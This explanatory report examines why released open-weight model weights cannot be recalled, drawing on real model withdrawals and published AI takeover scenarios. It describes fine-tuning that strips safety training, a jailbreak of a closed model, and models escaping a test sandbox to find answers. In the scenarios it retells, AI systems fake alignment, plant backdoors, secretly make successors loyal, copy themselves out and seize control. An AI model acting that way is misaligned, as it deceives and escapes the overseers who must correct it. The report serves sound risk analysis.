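# Why released AI model weights cannot be recalled, and what that means for scenarios of misaligned AI

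## What does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples, and their final values determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

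OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The resulting model is a file of about 61 gibibytes and runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller model takes up about 13 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Weights are very expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy, so a developer who publishes a model cannot get it back.

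People often call models with published weights "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey with contributions from more than a hundred experts, uses the term "open-weight" instead. This is because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models. The distinction matters little for recall, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

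Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world can only build on somebody else's. With the weights, a small team can adapt a model to a neglected language, or run it locally to keep sensitive data from outside companies. Publishing also helps safety research. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety work on a near-frontier system possible. These benefits, like the losses, arise because nobody has to ask the developer's permission.

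A developer can also publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly. Z.AI's handling of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 fits this point. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

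### The same fault in a closed and an open model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues use the episode to show what the developer of a closed model can do when something goes wrong after release. It can monitor how people use the model to notice problems, put a filter in front of the model while it works on a repair, and then load the repaired version or an older one onto its servers. If nothing else helps, it can switch the model off. Each of these steps reaches all users at once because every request goes through the developer's servers.

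Four months later the same company published gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. If evaluators had found the GPT-4o fault in that model instead, OpenAI could have trained and posted a corrected version and asked Hugging Face and similar sites to delete the old file, but it would have had to rely on people to switch. Each holder of the old version would have had to hear about the fault, care about it, download the new file and check that their own software still worked. Anyone who had built a modified model from the faulty one would have had to redo the modification on the corrected version, and the users of that modified model would then have had to switch too.

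Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. Up to that point a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, and past it none of these options exists. (A closed developer keeps them only as long as nobody steals the file. Up to December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed.)

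### Four losses

It helps to separate what goes missing, because different kinds of harm depend on different parts of it.

The most obvious thing a developer gives up is the ability to withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the model card for gpt-oss, warning that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

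A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to ensure that a flaw gets fixed, even if it is content for the model to stay in use. A patch works where it replaces the faulty version, and each holder of open weights decides whether to replace it. This matters more when many products share one base model. Tse and colleagues describe how an unresolved flaw in a popular base model spreads into everything developers build on it and can make those products fail together, while the fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

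A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor what happens on other people's machines. The developer of a closed model can check usage for signs of abuse and trace an incident to an account, although even it sees little of what customers do with the answers. With an open model, the developer can examine modified versions that people post in public, or guess from abuse of comparable closed systems what is probably happening elsewhere. Hidden markers in the weights or the output help somewhat, but people can remove them. The lack of monitoring also lets attackers search an open model for weaknesses at leisure and then try what they find on similar closed models, where the same search would have attracted attention.

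Finally, the developer loses the ability to refuse individual users. A closed provider can check who its customers are, limit how much they use, and close their accounts. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might cause harm into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. Publishing the weights gives all four tiers access, with no way to exclude any of them. The tiers also help each other, because a professional team can remove a model's protections once and repost it for ordinary users to download.

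### How fine-tuning removes safeguards

Some of a model's protections are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave these filters out, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted. Other protections are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing those takes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

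*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker need not collect the examples, because the safe version of the model will write them if prompted in the right way. They also cite work on "unlearning", in which developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading unlearning methods, apparently because they had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Models learn most of what they know in the long first phase of training, before safety training, so removing the safety training leaves that knowledge in place. Leaving dangerous material out of the first phase is therefore a more durable safeguard,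 though a model trained that way can still use such material when somebody supplies it in a prompt.

Removing a model's refusals is easier than adding new abilities. To make a model more dangerous, an attacker needs a suitable dataset, computing power and skill. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become by fine-tuning it for biological and cyber harm with the company's own training tools, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in both areas. This was reassuring about that model in August 2025, but it is little evidence about the stronger models that developers have published since.

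Researchers found that the fine-tuning attack worked on both Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* includes the objection that restricting weights therefore doesn't address the problem, because any model that outsiders may fine-tune has the same weakness. The objection is right about the weakness, but a company that sells fine-tuning holds the altered model on its own servers, so it can inspect the training examples, delete the result, or stop offering the service. Nobody has those options with a downloaded model, and the altered version can circulate like the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

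### What still works after release

Publishing weights is irrevocable, but hosting sites can still reduce a model's use by taking its files down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who mostly will not look for a copy elsewhere. Takedowns do much less to stop motivated people, who can find a rehosted copy or may have saved one. People who modify a model and upload it again often drop the original restrictions on its use. Licences are hard to enforce in any case. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

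The hardware needed for the largest models allows some control over their use. Running and fine-tuning them takes substantial expertise and computing power. Many users would have to rent the computing power, and a large cloud provider can refuse to serve a particular model or customer. This works if the provider knows what is running on its machines. It does not stop organisations that have their own data centres, or anyone running a model that fits on a laptop.

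Old models also fall out of use. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. That is fast turnover, but download counts don't include old copies that are still running.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Whether these losses matter depends on how a released model comes to do harm. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer and user did not intend. It can arise because training rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, or because the model generalises wrongly from its training examples. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored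 it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is latent if it is present at release but testing has not revealed it.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reproduces a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, which adds that the operator can no longer hold the system back or "revert the system to a previous safe state". A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately loses the ability to revert other people's copies, even if the model is behaving well. Researchers also distinguish a passive form of loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, from an active form, in which AI systems evade or oppose oversight. The active form is at issue here.

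According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against oversight, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The developer of a closed model has some control over that setting throughout the model's life. With open weights, whoever runs a copy decides whether it gets internet access, money or permission to execute code.

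Harm can follow from a released model by four routes:

1. A person misuses it. This is already happening: modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.
2. The model has latent misalignment. The developer publishes it in good faith, and the fault shows itself later in copies that the developer cannot reach.
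3. Someone's later fine-tuning makes the model misaligned, possibly without their noticing.
4. Someone deliberately or carelessly lets the model run without oversight, for instance by giving it funds and rented servers and telling it to keep itself going.

For the third route, Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often fail to flag the damage. These findings concern the loss of safe behaviour, but the claim that an ordinary fine-tune could leave a model pursuing aims of its own is stronger and needs separate evidence.

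Route 4 lies between misuse and loss of control. Someone who sets an AI agent loose to cause damage is misusing it, but the result may be a system that no one can stop, including that person. Someone who does it carelessly intends no harm, so "misuse" does not fit. "Misalignment" also fits badly if the model is doing exactly what its user told it to do.

Authors define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues include systems that someone directs to undermine control, and list malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to an AI system as possible motives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems as a way loss of control could occur. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*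 (2026), active loss of control can come from "deliberate design choices" as well as from unintended behaviour. But according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most discussion of the term is about takeover by capable and misaligned AI. That narrower reading excludes an obedient agent that someone uses recklessly.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Yet their accident risks include a base model's ability to game post-deployment monitoring, which every product built on that model inherits. Bengio and colleagues mention nearly the same inherited flaw and refer the reader to their section on loss of control. Much of the disagreement over whether openness matters more for misuse or for loss of control comes from differences in how authors classify risks,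 so comparing their conclusions requires knowing which routes to harm each author counted and under which heading.

The question of who holds the weights is especially hard to avoid in a narrative scenario, which describes how AI development might unfold as a sequence of events in which companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another. An author who gives only a probability of disaster can leave the question open, but when somebody in a story discovers that a model is misaligned, the author has to decide what they can do about it. The company can shut the model down only if it holds every copy. If it published the weights a year earlier, it can post a warning and a corrected version, and the author must then work out who is still running the old one.

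## What has happened when someone tried to pull a model back?

Companies have pulled models back since 2023 because some had missed a problem in testing, one was complying with a government order, and OpenAI once wanted people to use a newer model instead. A company could end everyone's access to a closed model, so the arguments were about whether it should. If the model was open, the company could delete its own page, but other people decided what happened to the copies.

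### Faults that testing missed

OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored how people used it over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to destabilise the service. The whole episode lasted roughly four days, and OpenAI took about half of that time to notice the problem.

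OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. One suspected cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers over good ones. This was a small, real case of latent misalignment. It was easy to detect because the model wasn't hiding anything, and users noticed within days.

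Microsoft had also missed a test a year earlier, with an open model. Its researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the developers said they were unfamiliar with a new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the files and that they re-uploaded them to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers, and it still invited people to try the model in the post that described Microsoft's withdrawal.

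Microsoft acted much faster than OpenAI did, but it made little difference, because a few hours is plenty of time to copy a file. But WizardLM-2 is weak evidence about how people would treat a model known to be dangerous. Nobody had found anything wrong with it, and it was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x22B, which stayed available throughout. The people who kept their copies were ignoring a missed formality, and some might have behaved differently if Microsoft had announced that the model could do serious harm.

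Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in March 2023, even though it was giving the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Presumably one of the approved recipients leaked them, rather than someone stealing them from Meta's servers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but a torrent has no single host that can remove it. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

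### Withdrawals under outside pressure

The fastest large withdrawal so far came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

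The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived, and he got an error message with a suggestion to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later, but Anthropic had deployed the model to what it called "hundreds of millions of people", and no user had a copy they could keep using.

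Restoring the models took longer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards and identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 in July got the filtered version, whereas with an open model they could have left the filter out.

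It is less clear whether the shutdown protected anyone. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, every one it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result because it was arguing that the order was unjustified. But if the result is right, the government had removed one model with this ability while people could still use several others that had it. A similar order against Kimi K2.7 could perhaps have stopped American cloud companies from serving it, but it could not have stopped people who had already downloaded the model from running it.

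The episode also depended on the company's cooperation. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Anthropic complied once there was a legal order, but objected that recalls over such a narrow flaw would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026), a congressman sponsoring a bill to require a shutdown ability, complained that the models' removal showed Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered nothing between inaction and a full shutdown. Anthropic and the government never agreed on whether there was a good reason for the removal, and a mechanism that can shut down a model in five hours would work just as well without one.

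The grounds for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, were much stronger. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, published in December 2023, reports that researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train such models. David Thiel, who wrote the report, later called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such imagery. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still stayed on its original Hugging Face page until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. Runway did not mention abuse and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

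By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years. Stability AI, which had funded its development, had once requested its removal, claiming that the release was a leak of its intellectual property, but soon dropped the request, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's page was also not the only source. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the model had been hosted on both Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

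Runway's removal did have one practical effect. Many programs contain only a model's address on Hugging Face and download the file when they need it, so a program that used Runway's address would fail on any machine that had not already stored the model. A Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a short notice in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down* telling anyone still using the old address to switch to another. That is a small repair for someone who maintains their software, but an abandoned program would stop working, and a casual user might give up, as Bengio and colleagues would expect.

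### Users who wanted to keep a model

OpenAI ran into a different kind of difficulty when it tried to retire GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, who protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. These posts came from only 381 accounts, so they tell us little about ordinary users, but OpenAI gave way within days. (Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts it at 24 hours.)

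OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o after restoring it, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posting under the name roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. A loyal group of users was campaigning to keep the model at the time.

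The second attempt succeeded. OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed. Users protested again, but the company went ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Retiring this model, which many people liked, took six months from the first attempt, whereas rolling back the flattering update had taken a day once OpenAI decided to do it.

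Even then, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers through its programming interface. But Wu notes that the latest fixed version there dated from November 2024. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the interface version that had followed ChatGPT's later updates. Users who had grown attached to that later version could no longer use it anywhere, and only OpenAI could bring it back.

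A company's ability to withdraw a closed model hinders research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that studies of retired closed models can no longer be replicated, whereas anyone with the hardware can keep running a known version of an open one. Likewise, if a company withdraws a closed model for misbehaving, outside safety researchers can't investigate why it misbehaved unless the company gives them special access.

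In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. The site gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed the files, which left time for users to organise an archiving effort on the chat service Discord. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. GPT-4o's users could not save that model during OpenAI's two weeks' notice, because they had no access to its weights.

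Nobody knows how many people used those 5,000 models or the re-uploaded copies of WizardLM-2. So although the open cases show that copies survived, they provide much less evidence about how much harm, if any, those copies did.

### Do people switch to a corrected version?

No one seems to have directly measured how many holders of a faulty open-weight model switch to a corrected one, but public records of which models software projects load give some idea.

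Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 323 open-source projects on GitHub that use open models. They compared each release of a project with the one before it, starting when the project adopted its first model. They did the same for software libraries, the ready-made code that most programs rely on.

| | Open models | Software libraries |
| --- | --- | --- |
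| Releases that changed any of them | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Release lines that ever removed one | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Replacements, as a share of all changes | 3.1% | 0.35% |

Developers mostly add models and leave the old ones in place. A project may have several release lines, each a series of successive versions. Among the lines whose number of models grew, the typical one ended with twice as many as it started with. Developers documented a reason for 328 of the 1,426 changes to models, and only 11 of those 328 changes were responses to an update of the model or of related software. People already worry about how slowly developers replace faulty libraries, yet projects are much readier to drop a library than a model.

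These figures may not predict how developers would respond to a recall. The projects mostly use small, specialised models, and the one developers added most often was bert-base-uncased, which Google released in 2018 and nobody needs to recall. Developers might react faster to a public warning about a dangerous chatbot than to a routine improvement. But Banyongrakkul and colleagues selected mature, active projects, so neglected software probably does worse.

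Their method compares model names, so it would also miss updates made under the same name. A program that fetches a model from Hugging Face by name will normally get the current version. If the developer replaces the faulty file and keeps the name, the correction can reach such programs without anybody deciding to install it. This is the closest thing open models have to a central patch, and it may be more useful than the low replacement figures suggest. It doesn't help people who have saved their own copy, set their software to stay on a particular version, or built a modified model from the faulty one. Developers also don't always keep their own pages consistent. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes models whose Hugging Face and GitHub versions change independently.

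Users do not seem very worried about depending on unmaintained models. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 9.5% of model users put this among their top three concerns about reuse, compared with 22% of model producers.

This evidence is compatible with the fast turnover that Özcan and colleagues found among Hugging Face's most downloaded text models, if people starting something new pick a recent model while existing software keeps the one it has. A faulty model would then stop attracting most new users within a year or two but keep many of its existing ones for much longer. Closed models don't keep old users in this way. GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT by Wu's count, and GPT-5.1 only about four months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a single date, 11 March 2026, on which GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT for everyone.

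### Models that could not resist

In all these cases the obstacles to withdrawal were human. Users wanted to keep a model, developers didn't get round to replacing one, and the US government forced a withdrawal and then reversed it. None of the models could have resisted withdrawal by copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to keep it running for its own purposes. (The OpenAI models that escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026 were more capable in this respect, but they were looking for the answers to a test, and nobody was trying to withdraw them.) The hours and days that closed withdrawals took are therefore how long a cooperative company needed to switch off a passive system. The record also shows that copies of open models outlast a takedown even when the model does nothing to help.

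## What role do released weights play in published AI scenarios?

Published scenarios range from short stories to long forecasts based on trends and interviews with experts. In most of them, people use released weights to do deliberate harm, while the AI systems that escape human control come from models a company had kept private. One story is an exception, in which a company publishes a model even though some of its researchers suspect that its systems only pretend to be aligned.

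### A takeover from inside the company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the story splits into two endings. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and stops using it in the "slowdown" ending.

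In AI 2027, several rival models, one of them open-weight, catch up in early 2026 with Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1. AI 2027 does not mention the open-weight model again or say what became of its successors.

The next important weights to get out are stolen. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy Agent-2 in 25 pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. Nobody tries to get the copy back. The US government tightens security at OpenBrain and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main computers off from outside networks. A month before the theft, OpenBrain's safety team had found that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it got out. The stolen copy does none of this. It speeds up Chinese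 research, but the theft isn't how humans lose control, because AI 2027 treats Agent-2 as mostly aligned.

The danger of leaked weights is clearest with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of OpenBrain's best model that the company offers to the public in July 2027. OpenBrain removed material about biological weapons from the training data, but after an outside evaluator fine-tunes the model on such material from public sources, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making these weapons. The government believes terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. This does not happen, because they can only use the model on OpenBrain's servers, where it is very hard to trick into helping them.

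In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini is derived from Agent-3, which the scenario describes as misaligned, though not scheming against the company. The scenario doesn't discuss what might happen if thousands of people held copies of such a model. In this part of the story, the weights matter only because somebody might steal them and use them as a weapon.

Agent-4, the model that leads to the disaster, never leaves OpenBrain's data centres. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats other rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain relies on it for cybersecurity and for designing the next model. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why they don't have it escape. Somebody would probably notice an escape eventually, whereas a model that seems trustworthy gets to design its successor and can secretly make that successor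 loyal to itself. They admit they could be wrong, since an AI might find it hard to align a successor, expect mild consequences if caught, or want copies that can act quickly without human approval.

If the footnote is right, a misaligned AI's most valuable asset is its position inside the company. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies running on OpenBrain's computers, and people trust it to build its successor. Someone who downloaded its weights would have neither the computers nor the trust. Publishing the weights would therefore add fairly little to this route to takeover, although it could create other dangers.

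In October 2027, a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide how to respond to signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains the government's trust and makes a deal with China's equally misaligned AI. Their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

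In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers first cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had been using to coordinate. Then they isolate saved versions from previous weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and restart older models such as Agent-3. As with GPT-4o, the rollback works because the company controls the copies in use. If OpenBrain had released Agent-4's weights, researchers could still have exposed the lies, but they could have switched off only their own copies.

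Later in the slowdown ending, the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only AI systems that comply with a treaty. In the scenario, nobody has to find every old chip, because once most of each country's computing power runs on the new ones, the AIs on them can hunt down hidden data centres. This might also work against stray copies of a published model, though in the story it takes two superintelligent AIs to arrange the replacement. The method could also help misaligned AIs, which use a similar replacement in the race ending to install their joint successor.

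### Models that copy themselves out

In other scenarios, the AI escapes. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a model called U3 gets past its developer's oversight, gives itself to spies, and slips onto the internet from an insecure cloud server without anyone noticing. The escaped copies work with those still inside the company to develop biological weapons, which they release in 30 major cities.

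In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, by Gabriel Mukobi, DeepMind knows its most advanced system has escaped and announces that it will focus on disabling the system. Days later, the AI is making demands of the US president.

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, governments try to lock down the internet to stop an escaped AI that has taken over about a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux operating system. The lockdown cuts off the companies that obey it, but many of the networks the AI is using keep running. A recall of an open-weight model would have a similar weakness, since the people who delete their copies when asked are probably not the ones to worry about.

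Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* has a milder version. Several weak AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers, which reminds security experts of the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988. They are one of several pressures that lead governments to take control of computing infrastructure, and they don't threaten to take over the world. (The Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of the OpenBrain story, also starts with weak AIs that copy themselves.)

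These escapes put the AI roughly where an open-weight model is from the day of its release, on machines its developer doesn't control. But people can learn from an escape that something is wrong. In Mukobi's story, DeepMind knows at once that it has a problem, while a company that publishes a model it believes to be safe gets no warning.

### Scenarios with powerful open models

*The future of AI*, written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. Bengüsü Özcan co-wrote both it and *Beyond the Binary*. Open-weight models are important in several of the scenarios, and *The future of AI* credits them with spreading innovation and preventing a few companies from holding all the power. It presents misuse as the main drawback of openness.

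The ending called "Decentralised mayhem" describes a release in detail. In late 2027 an American company, OmniAI, has a model that is good at persuading people and at finding weaknesses in software. OmniAI publishes the weights, as it usually does, but this time it keeps back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. It also trains the model in a way that is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. Outside developers soon write their own agent software. In December a research group defeats the fine-tuning protection without making the model less capable, and uncensored versions spread online.

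OmniAI can only warn people to improve their security, and few listen. Criminals use the agents to hack smaller companies and local governments on a huge scale. US authorities contain one breach by shutting down thousands of infected servers, but the shutdown causes billions of dollars of damage. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The ban applies to future releases, and the scenario states that "rollback is impossible" for the weights already online.

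A closed model causes the main incident in "Diplomacy". FrontierAI's agent, Nova, secretly leaves itself a backdoor into the company's systems while helping engineers with cybersecurity. Months later, a user keeps telling it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova decides it could do this better outside the company's control, so it copies its weights to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before outside investigators recognise its writing style. FrontierAI, the US military's Cyber Command and the large cloud companies then shut down the servers.

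This is the most successful recall of escaped copies in any of these stories. It works because Nova needs rented machines that cloud companies can switch off, and because nobody else has the weights. If Nova had been open-weight, the same operation could have removed those copies, but another user could have started the model again the next day. Later in the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. By then their stated concern is terrorists, although the incident that changed public opinion involved a closed model acting on its own.

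"Take-off" comes closest to a story in which a released model later proves misaligned. In late 2027, a small team of researchers at FrontierAI worries that the company's models behave too perfectly. They suspect the models have learned what evaluators want to see and may be hiding different goals. Executives dismiss the concern. Before the end of the year, FrontierAI publishes an open-weight agent that it describes as artificial general intelligence. The agent is five months behind the company's best systems and uses mostly public methods. "Take-off" doesn't say whether the agent has the fault the researchers suspected.

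In early 2029, a Chinese company, UnboundAI, goes further by publishing the two smaller of its superintelligent Sage models, though it keeps the largest closed. A terrorist group uses a version without safeguards to help design a virus. Intelligence agencies detect the plot late, and a strict lockdown stops an outbreak after a few deaths. The scenario also describes, in one sentence, curious users who let AI agents loose online during the same period to see what they will do without constraints. This is the careless form of the fourth route to harm, in which somebody lets a model run without oversight.

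In the "Loss of control" ending, people discover in 2032 that most of the world's advanced AIs were never aligned. The AIs had waited until they controlled enough of the economy, armed forces and digital infrastructure, then killed or blackmailed political and corporate leaders. The ending doesn't specify whether the published Sage models took part. Nobody attempts a recall, which by then would be as hopeless for FrontierAI's closed model, Pantheon, as for the open ones. But FrontierAI had more than three years in which it might have switched Pantheon off, an option UnboundAI never had with the models it published.

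Keeping weights closed also causes problems in some scenarios. In "Silicon blackmail", American restrictions on large open models leave Europe dependent on a few companies, which then suspend their services there. In "Unstable pause", a ban on releasing the best models means that most outside safety researchers can test their ideas only on older ones, which may be too weak to hide deceptive behaviour. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that its AI is probably misaligned and that they could prove it if they had the weights, but China suspects a trick and refuses. In the last two scenarios, access to the weights might have helped people keep control.

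### The scenarios side by side

The table leaves out scenarios in which no particular AI model is the main danger.

| Scenario | Who holds the dangerous model | How it gets out | Do published weights matter? | Kind of harm | Attempt at recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | OpenBrain | It stays inside and gains authority | No | Loss of control | None |
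| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | OpenBrain | It stays inside | No | Loss of control, averted | Succeeds |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain | It doesn't | As a danger if they leaked | Misuse, averted | Not needed |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Its developer, then spies as well | Spies and an insecure server | No | Loss of control | None, as nobody notices |
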